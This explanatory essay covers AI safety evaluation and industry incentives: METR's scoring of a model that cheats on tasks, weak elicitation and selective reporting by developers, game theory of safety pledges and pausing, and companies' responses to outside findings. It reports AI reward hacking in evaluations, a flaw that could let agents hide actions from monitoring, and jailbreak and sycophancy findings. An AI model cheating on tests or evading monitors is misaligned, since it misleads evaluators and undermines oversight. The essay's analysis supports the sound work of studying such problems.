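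METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task six times. It solves the task once and fails twice without cheating. In the other three attempts, it gets the right result by cheating. The table shows its success rate on this hypothetical task beside METR's real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the imaginary task | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
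|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 6 (17%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 1 of 3 (33%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 4 of 6 (67%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the imaginary case, the rule determines whether the model's success rate on 20-hour tasks is above or below 50%, and so whether its horizon looks longer or shorter than 20 hours. The real estimates moved so far partly because METR had few long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative tasks. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

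Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheats has a drawback. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success overstates the ability to do the work, although finding a hidden weakness in a test is a skill that matters for hacking. Discarding the runs would be fair only if the model cheated about equally on easy and hard tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

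How cheating is scored also changes the model's ranking. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Inconsistent scoring can also distort a comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. METR first estimated about 13 hours for that model, then about 6 once reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. Comparing the 13 hours with the later model's 11.3 would suggest that OpenAI's models had got slightly worse. When cheating earns no credit for either model, the estimate nearly doubles, from about 6 hours to 11.3.

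Even with a common rule for scoring cheating, evaluators must still recognise it. METR searches for suspicious runs using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review them. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators that both count cheating as failure could therefore get different results because one wrote clearer instructions or caught more of the cheating.

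### How far common practice has got

Developers have so far agreed on terms more than on methods. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum added a report on outside assessments to its series on safety frameworks, which already covered risk thresholds, capability tests and safeguards. The report sorts these assessments by purpose: to confirm a developer's own work, to try different methods on the same question, or to supply missing expertise. But the Forum acknowledges that member firms often differ in their goals and approaches, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards. The report describes current practice and does not prescribe a standard.

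OpenAI's playbook came closer to a protocol, since it matches each kind of claim with a suitable harness and lists what a report should contain. It is still one company's proposal, and it leaves out tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, which OpenAI thought needed more research. A common report format would help readers see when two results were not comparable, but it would not make them comparable, because evaluators could still choose different tasks and budgets.

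In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. News Ghana's *AI Rivals' Safety Tests Expose Critical Flaws, Experts Warn* reported that each gave the other access to versions with weaker safeguards. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help with simulated requests about bioweapons and terrorist attacks, while OpenAI found problems with flattery and with following instructions in Anthropic's models. These findings do not show that the public products would have behaved the same way. Each company also used its own tests, so they exchanged methods rather than following a common protocol. The exercise did show that two close rivals could give each other access without a law requiring it.

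Government institutes had tried joint testing the year before. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, on biology, hacking and software development, with each institute largely using its own tests. That November, an international network of such institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 and reported that even small differences in method affected the results. Two years later the work was still at an early stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help developers establish best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but said it did not seek to impose requirements.

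One evaluator can also create a common method by testing different developers' models itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, done in partnership with the companies, and tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), done without company involvement. The developers did not have to agree on anything. But METR can test only models that are public or that a company chooses to show it, and it does not have the staff to test every release.

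AI companies still do most safety testing internally. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators had no uniform rules and less power than the companies they assessed. The people NPR interviewed also questioned how well current tests predict a model's behaviour in the real world.

### Whether protocols enforce themselves

The slow progress might suggest that somebody has to force developers to use a common protocol. The case against that has three steps:

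1. Every developer gains from comparable results.
2. Once a method is common, no developer gains by using another.
3. So agreement on a method is enough, and nobody has to enforce it.

If the first two steps are right, developers have the coordination problem of the earlier protocol table.

With common protocols, developers can run one set of tests instead of a different set for each customer and government, and those with strong safeguards can prove it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance benchmarks, proposed a safety benchmark in 2024. In IEEE Spectrum's *Announcing a Benchmark for AI Safety*, its leaders argued that common measurement had driven rapid gains in computing and could do the same for safety. But good performance scores reward companies directly because fast hardware sells. Safety scores have a similar effect only if customers care about them.

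Comparable results can also hurt a company. Suppose attackers get past one company's safeguards in 2% of attempts and past a rival's in 20%. Both can advertise good results if they use different tests, but with a common test the rival loses customers. The rival may still adopt the common test if customers distrust any company that doesn't, but then it is complying because of customer pressure, not because a shared method is convenient. The first step therefore holds for developers that expect to do well, and only sometimes for the rest.

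Developers that want a common method may still disagree about which one. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own software for AI agents, and suggests the open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' models. Its reason is sensible, since many people use OpenAI's models through Codex. But a harness that OpenAI developed for its own models may suit them better than a rival's, and the rival could make the same argument for its own software. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to settle such questions through a joint standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Other companies may then have to accept a method they did not help write.

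Companies must also repeat this bargaining because AI tests become outdated quickly. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Software can check whether a program works, but people had to judge these evaluations, so a common protocol would need evaluators to agree on what counts as useful. The title of METR's own account, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that this problem will grow.

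Bargaining and repeated updates make agreement harder to reach, but these are still coordination problems. The second step of the argument has a more serious problem because a company that would have to add expensive safeguards after a high score can formally follow the common method while putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities.

Let *q* be the chance that a thorough test would put the model over the threshold, and *r* the smaller chance that a weak test would. Crossing the threshold costs the company *C*. If it tests weakly, outsiders notice with probability *d*, and being found out costs it *D*. The weak test pays when:

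(*q* − *r*)*C* > *dD*

Suppose *q* is 60%, *r* is 20% and the safeguards would cost $50 million. A weak test saves $20 million on average. If outsiders have a 10% chance of noticing and the scandal would cost $100 million, the expected penalty is $10 million, so the company gains by testing weakly. For a much less capable model, *q* might be 2% and *r* 1%. The saving would be $0.5 million, less than the expected penalty, so the company would do better to test properly. The incentive to test weakly therefore grows as models approach the threshold.

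This is a motivation problem if the inequality holds even when every rival tests thoroughly. But *C* may depend on the rivals, because the company loses fewer customers if their models also cross the threshold and they have to add the same safeguards. Suppose this lowers *C* to $20 million. A weak test now saves only $8 million, which is less than the expected penalty. The company then has an assurance problem, because it would test properly if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

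These figures are made up, and they do not show that any developer has weakened a test on purpose. OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure and gives evaluators guidance on getting the most from its models. A developer wants a high score when it sells a model to programmers and a low one when the same ability would trigger safeguards, so an outsider could partly check for weak elicitation by comparing the safety result with the company's advertised results. If the model did noticeably worse on the same tasks in the safety test, the company would need to explain the gap.

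Selective reporting is even harder to detect. Suppose a model averages 50% on a test, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and counts as safe if it scores below 46%. A single run has about a one-in-five chance of falling below the threshold, but five runs have about a 70% chance of producing at least one score that low. If the company reports only the lowest of the five, the model will usually appear safe. A protocol can prevent this by requiring the company to register its runs in advance and report all of them. Earlier arrangements were looser. When Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute agreed in February 2025 to develop tests together, developers were to have the option of sharing their results with government institutes, according to *Scale AI, USAI Safety Institute Partner to Advance AI Model Evaluation* (Jamison, 2025).

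Outside evaluators do not remove this difficulty if the developer controls what they may publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

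Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it judged that its models had not reached the threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine that claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated in November that progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

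On those figures, whether Anthropic had reached the threshold depends on which acceleration counts. It was at about 2, which meets the threshold, if all the acceleration counts, but at about 1.8, just short, if only the part due to AI does. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's August judgment may still have been right at the time, because METR's estimate was for October, after the company had trained newer internal models. Such a dispute can arise without anyone being dishonest. But Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment on the point that may decide the matter.

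The third step, that agreement suffices, would have a gap even if every company tested thoroughly and reported everything, because people can draw different conclusions from the same results. In its May 2026 review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, even though METR had access to additional non-public material. A protocol could reduce such disagreements by stating in advance what conclusion each result permits, but developers that expect high scores would have reason to resist strict rules.

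Sharing a test can also make it less useful. Developers may train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving safety. If every evaluator relies on the same test, they will all miss the same dangers. The protocol therefore works better if evaluators keep some tasks secret and run their own tests as well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using different methods to check whether a developer's conclusions hold up.

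### Where motivation enters

Agreeing on most of a protocol can be a coordination problem if companies write it before anyone knows which models will do badly. At that stage, developers have little to gain from an odd definition of the threat, a strange human baseline or a private report format, and they can agree to score cheating as failure. Once a developer knows that one scoring rule puts its model at 11 hours and another at 270, it has an interest in which rule is chosen.

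Motivation problems begin during testing, when more effort might produce a result that costs the developer money. A protocol can make weak testing harder by setting a minimum budget, requiring the developer to report every run, and letting an outside evaluator with full access repeat the most important runs. In the inequality above, these measures reduce the difference between *q* and *r* and raise *d*, the chance of detection. If developers agree to these measures early and somebody checks compliance, most may find it easier to test properly than to cheat.

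None of this reduces *C*. A developer whose model crosses the threshold still has to pay for the safeguards or delay the release, and a rival with a less capable model may not have to do either. Whether the developer acts on the result depends on its reasons for keeping its promise.

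## Reasons to keep a pledge that costs something

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that crosses a danger threshold, and a thorough test shows that its new model has crossed it. Keeping the promise will cost months of sales. Several motives might still lead the company to keep it, though each can fail. Its managers may believe in the danger. The company may fear a bad reaction from customers or staff, new laws, or a court finding that it was less careful than its competitors. It may also expect its rivals to keep their promises in return.

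### Five motives

Managers who think a model could cause a disaster need no outside reason to hold it back. Askell and colleagues usually assume that companies care only about profit, to study a bad case, but they find this implausible because the people who run and staff these companies care about others. They also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can make them so. However, belief in the danger is a weak motive if managers expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway. It can even lead a manager to break the pledge. If she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals, she may release the model because she believes the world is safer if her company stays ahead.

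A good reputation with customers is worth protecting only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and complex AI models are at least as hard to judge. Customers also have little reason to punish developers for harm to outsiders. A firm that buys a model to write software loses nothing directly if someone else uses the same model to make a weapon.

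A company may keep a promise to avoid losing researchers. Developers compete hard for good ones, and staff are better informed than customers about what the company does. This motive fails if only a small team knows about the breach, if employees own shares whose value depends on the launch, or if the rivals they might join are no more careful.

Fear of regulation deters breaches less than it might seem to, because a new law's burden is spread across all the companies. Suppose a strict law would leave each of ten developers 10 points worse off, and one developer's breach raises the chance of such a law by 5 percentage points. On average, the industry loses 5 points from the breach, but the developer responsible loses only 0.5, so it will go ahead if it gains 1 point. A very prominent company whose breach would raise the chance by 20 percentage points would lose 2 points on average, so it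 would hold back for the same gain. Fear of regulation deters nobody if a law seems very unlikely or certain to come anyway.

Courts often judge whether a company was negligent partly by what others in its industry do. If most developers hire outside auditors, one that does not will find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Breaking a pledge therefore becomes legally riskier as more companies keep it. But if the whole industry is careless, each company can point to the others in its defense. Liability also fails as a motive when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damages exceed what the company can pay.

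Finally, a company may keep its promise now so that its rivals keep theirs later. This motive can work without pressure from customers, courts or governments if rivals can see what the company does and the company expects to compete with them long enough for their future behavior to matter.

### When repetition is enough

Suppose the two companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma face the same choice with every new generation of models. In each round, they get 3 each if both comply and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets −1. Each company complies until a breach comes to light, then defects in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *q* be the chance that a breach comes to light, and let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now.

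- A breach gains the company 4 − 3 = 1 immediately.
- If the breach comes to light, the company gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The discounted loss is 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*).
- The expected loss is therefore 2*qd*/(1 − *d*).

The company does at least as well by complying when the expected loss is 1 or more, which means:

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*)

If *d* is 0.8, the required chance of detection is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, so detecting one breach in eight is enough. If *d* is 0.4, the required chance is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If *d* is below one-third, even certain detection is not enough. The threshold is the same for a company that plans to keep breaching until it is detected, because it faces the same comparison in each round.

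The number *d* reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a company with a *d* of 0.8 comes to think the race has a 50% chance of ending before the next generation of models, its *d* falls to 0.4. A shortage of cash, an expected takeover or a belief that the next model will decide the race also lowers *d*. Askell and colleagues note that the AI race may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finishing line, which would make this kind of cooperation easier. Long gaps between tests of a promise make it harder, because the next round is further off.

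One unusually valuable model can lead a company to break its pledge, just as a short horizon can. With a *d* of 0.8, a company whose breach is certain to be detected loses cooperation worth 8. If releasing a breakthrough model early is worth 10, no amount of monitoring will make the company wait.

Companies still need some trust when the game is repeated, because it is also stable for both to defect in every round. Suppose breaches always come to light, and company A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is cooperative, meaning it will comply for as long as A does, and a probability 1 − *p* that B will always defect. With a *d* of 0.8, complying in the first round gains A 8 − 1 = 7 if B is cooperative and loses it 2 if B is not, so A complies when *p* is at least 2/9, or 22%. With a *d* of 0.4, complying gains A only 1/3 if B is cooperative, so *p* must be at least 6/7, or 86%. Repetition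 has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, which is harder to solve when the companies are less patient.

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that help companies cooperate, and the factors affect this calculation in different ways. The table shows what happens when *d* is 0.4 and each payoff improves by half a point. Without any improvement, the required chance of detection is 75%.

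| Factor | Meaning | Change | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | *p* rises | 75% |
| Shared Upside | Both gain a lot by cooperating | 3 becomes 3.5 | 30% |
| Low Exposure | A company loses little by cooperating alone | −1 becomes −0.5 | 75% |
| Low Advantage | A company gains little by defecting alone | 4 becomes 3.5 | 37.5% |
| Shared Downside | Both lose a lot if both defect | 1 becomes 0.5 | 60% |

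Trust and low exposure don't change how much detection is required, but they make a company more willing to start cooperating. For example, the half-point cut in exposure lowers the trust a company needs from 86% to 82%.

Under a grim trigger, each company keeps its safety promise because a breach would lead both to release faulty models from then on, and much of the harm would fall on the public. A false alarm would have the same result, and people can easily disagree in good faith about whether a company has kept its word, as they did over whether Anthropic had crossed its research threshold. The companies could agree to resume cooperation after a few rounds, but this milder punishment would work only if cheating were more likely to be detected.

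### When firms would slow down unaided

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Several rival chief executives soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

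In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk lasts until the threshold catches up, so a firm that pauses after building an unsafe system does not become safe immediately. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

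Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then stops and waits for the follower or the threshold. Once the firms are level, they move at full speed if they are below the threshold and at speed *g* if they are on it. If they are moderately above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would be worse for them than the risk.

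Only the leader has to slow down for a rival, which fits a model in which risk depends only on the most capable firm. In practice, a follower that rushes to catch up may also release something dangerous.

Whether the firms pace depends on how the risk compares with the cost of slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk of racing from the threshold as a single rate, λ. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. These two costs divide the possibilities into three:

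- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Slowing down costs more than the risk it avoids even if both do it, so this is Deadlock.
- If λ is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms have an assurance problem.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races.

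In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one-half, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Two firms that start level on the threshold each get 0.40 if they pace and about 0.34 if they race. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately. It therefore races if it expects its rival to race, although both would prefer to pace together.

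Two equally advanced firms do not face a prisoner's dilemma here because each sees the other's progress at once and can respond. Real developers keep their newest models private for a time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a firm's capability earns profits and creates risk but becomes visible to its rival only after a lag. A firm can then race in secret and keep its lead after the rival finds out. When the risk is between the two costs and never rises above the higher one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

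The longest lag that permits pacing depends heavily on the risk. With the same values for α, β and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the threshold, the longest lag in Fudenberg and Koh's formula is about seven times as long when λ is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Visibility therefore matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

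Patience and faster safety research also favour pacing. But when the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. More funding for safety research would help, but the firms might still need to build trust.

Some of the model's assumptions make cooperation easier. It has only two firms, and both know exactly where the threshold is and how the risk grows beyond it. In the climate experiments described earlier, even modest uncertainty about a threshold destroyed cooperation. The model also makes cooperation harder by assuming that the firms care about a disaster only for its effect on their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of the harm to society would pace more readily.

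### How people played a race

Unlike the firms in that model, people do not calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an online game in which pairs of strangers played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

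After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

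Unsafe play was tempting in every round because it earned 1.4 more points whatever the other player did, gained half a step, and added little risk. Suppose one player is unsafe once in a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe. Even if the maximum chance of a setback is 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries a 10% chance. The player wins the race and can expect (100 + 8 + 2.4) × 0.9 = 99.4 points, compared with 59 from staying safe throughout.

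If both players give in to the temptation every time, however, the risk accumulates. Two players who are always safe can expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points (50 + 9 × 2) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. They do worse than the safe pair if that chance is below 59/68, or about 87%, which happens once the maximum risk passes about 13%. With a maximum risk of 60% they can expect about 27 points each, and at 90% about 7.

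For players who make one choice and stick to it, the type of problem changes as the maximum risk rises. An always-unsafe player can expect 121.6 points, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, against an always-safe opponent, who can expect 5.4. It follows that:

- Up to about 13%, the players are in Deadlock.
- From 13% to 51%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- From 51% to 92%, they have an assurance problem.
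- Above 92%, being safe pays whatever the other player does.

None of the experiment's three versions fell in the prisoner's dilemma range, but it was still tempting to make a single unsafe move in all of them.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and used 338 in their main analysis. Players were unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. The data also did not support their prediction that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played.

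Players in the 10% group were unsafe 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that a higher risk makes people more careful, because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe play between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

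The clearer pattern came from an unplanned analysis. In one version, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. Another version, which allowed for differences between pairs, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe play only in some versions and after certain moves, while one of the simpler versions found a slight association in the opposite direction.

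The experiment suggests that reciprocity can spread bad conduct as well as good, and that telling competitors about a larger risk may not make them more careful. However, the players were strangers risking a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

### Promises with a penalty attached

If people respond to what their rivals do, it might help to know before the race who intends to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledging stage to a similar race between two developers. Unsafe development is again faster and cheaper, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out the unsafe developer's winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

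Without promises, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, both developers do better by being unsafe when the risk is below about 33%, and unsafe play spreads. Above about 78%, safe play spreads on its own. Between those levels, both developers would do better if both were safe, but unsafe play spreads. In an earlier version of the model with more than two developers, the range of risk in which safe play spreads on its own shrank and then disappeared as the number of developers grew.

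Han and colleagues then let each developer offer to commit to safety, with the commitment taking effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then plays unsafe can suffer a penalty that slows it down. Either the other developer imposes the penalty, which slows the punisher too, or an outside institution does. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to commit. There are five strategies:

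- commit, keep the promise and punish cheats
- commit and keep the promise, but leave the punishing to others
- commit and cheat
- refuse to commit and play unsafe
- refuse to commit but play safe anyway

When the risk was low, developers that refused to commit and played unsafe came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, where unsafe play had previously spread, the punishers did. At higher risks, developers that refused to commit but played safe did best. Refusing gave no advantage against the punishers, because punishers played safe only with developers that had also committed.

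How well punishment works depends heavily on how much it slows the punisher. A penalty of 1 cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still moves faster than the cheat, but if it slows the punisher from 1 to 0, the cheat pulls ahead. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when punishment was this inefficient. An outside institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race.

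One argument for voluntary commitments is that a rule punishing all unsafe development also discourages it when the risk is low and the development would be beneficial. But this argument is based only on the benefit to the developers. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, there would be a case for also restricting the developers that refuse to commit.

Han and colleagues regard the penalty as essential. The five pledges of 2023 to 2026 include the model's sign-up stage but have no penalty of their own. In the model's terms, a developer can commit and then cheat, and signing does not distinguish it from the other signatories.

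### Coordinated pausing, step by step

A promise to stop work because of a rival's discovery would severely test these motives. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every frontier developer should stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already released, and publish no related research. They would resume only after an investigation and adequate safety measures.

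The table shows which steps are self-enforcing when the other developers also do their part. It lists the third step's two actions separately because they have different incentives.

| Step | Self-enforcing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers test their models | Only well below the danger threshold | They want to know what a model can do, but near the threshold a failed test means a pause |
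| 2. A developer whose model fails pauses | Usually not | It loses sales, unless the model threatens the company itself |
| 3a. The other developers learn of the failure | Mostly | A developer that has to pause wants its rivals to pause too |
| 3b. The other developers pause | No | Each could gain customers while its rivals stand still |
| 4. The developer investigates and adds safeguards | Mostly, once it has paused | It needs to fix the model before it can resume |
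| 5. Developers wait until the model meets a safety threshold | No | The first to resume gains an advantage |

Pausing because of a rival's failed test is the hardest step. The other developers may have passed their own tests, and they can argue that their models are not similar to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to measure similarity. Repeated interaction does little to encourage cooperation if failures are rare, because a developer that ignores the first one may not need its rivals' cooperation again for years. Alaga and Schuett also expect public pressure to fade if pauses seldom happen.

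Because any failure stops everyone under the scheme, each developer benefits when its rivals' models are safe, which gives it a reason to share safety research with them. But a developer also has a reason to conceal a failure if it expects to be the only one that pauses. A developer that has fallen behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to protect its position.

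Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing in principle required no sacrifice, and the survey could not show who would stop work when a competitor's model failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the other three, developers sign a contract with one another, give a shared auditor authority over the pause, or follow a law that requires it. Alaga and Schuett favour the shared auditor for the near term. The auditor would run the tests, notify the other developers and decide when work could resume. Companies that want to restart would therefore no longer make that decision themselves in the fifth step, and it would be harder to pass the first step with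 a weak test.

If rivals agree among themselves to stop work, they could violate American or European competition law. A shared auditor might also reduce that risk. Alaga and Schuett advise American developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out of the scheme, so rivals may have few lawful ways to pressure those companies.

A developer that has signed a contract to pause could still keep working and pay the penalty. Suppose working through the pause is worth $500 million to the company and the penalty is $100 million. If it would lose nothing else, it gains $400 million by breaking its promise, even if everyone sees it do so.

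## What companies have done when a commitment became costly

The promises AI companies have actually made carry much smaller penalties than that, or none, so the companies' behavior shows how strong their other motives are. Outsiders seldom learn what a company would have had to give up to keep a promise. They can more easily check how it responds after someone else finds something dangerous in its model.

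### Responses to outside findings

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from a research centre at Harvard. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they drew 1,120 separate findings, which they then narrowed down:

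- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 findings met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- 154 of those 179, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to publish it and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. Only 25 findings had a response that met these criteria.

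Suppose an evaluator shows that a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, and the company adds a filter that blocks it. The finding still counts as having no response if the company announces "better biological safeguards" without mentioning the evaluator, or announces nothing. So if the coding is right, companies ignored at most 86% of the findings. If they fixed half of the 154 coded as having no response, they acted on 102 of all 179, or 57%, but nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

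Even evaluators who find a fault may not know whether the company has fixed it. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The patches may well be real, but a private assurance like this would not count as a response under the Belfer definition.

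The total also mixes easy repairs with burdensome ones. Companies with a motivation problem would quickly repair a leaking filter but leave a fault alone if repairing it meant withdrawing a popular feature. Companies that made repairs but saw no point in publicising them would have a low documented repair rate for both kinds of fault. Sorting the findings by the burden of the repair would help distinguish the two groups of companies. Some faults may also have no known repair, in which case the company was unable to comply.

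The study is stronger evidence about consequences. Casper and his colleagues found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one response involved binding action. Companies that ignored a finding therefore had little to fear from governments.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

A safety report is a small burden on a company unless it is unfinished on launch day, when the company must delay either the report or the launch. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would report publicly on what its models could and could not do. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first, short report on the model about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental.

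A lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because Google did write a good report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which examined how developers describe their tests for chemical and biological risks, counted Google's fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of that spring, alongside OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 4.

Part of the delay may have occurred because the companies had never agreed whether a report was due when the first members of the public got access or when a trial period ended. If that was the whole difficulty, agreeing on a date would have solved it. If Google would have launched before publishing the report even with an agreed date, it had a motivation problem, though a small one, since the report did appear. The episode fits both explanations, but a later launch under an agreed deadline would show which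 is right.

xAI is a harder case to excuse. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, found that ten of the sixteen, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade, Anthropic's, was a B-minus. xAI had only a draft framework at the deadline and did not finish it until August. It also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, about six weeks before it published a safety report on it.

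Lack of motivation is the most likely explanation for xAI's delay. If xAI had been waiting for others to go first, it would have moved once OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their frameworks, which all three did by the deadline. As a young company with a small safety team, it may have lacked the people to write one, but it was also building one of the world's largest computing centres and could have hired a few more staff. Writing a framework costs little, but a finished one limits what a company can do later without embarrassment, and a safety report gives critics something to quote.

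Later in 2025, xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The claim may have been true, but outsiders could not ask the testers what they had found.

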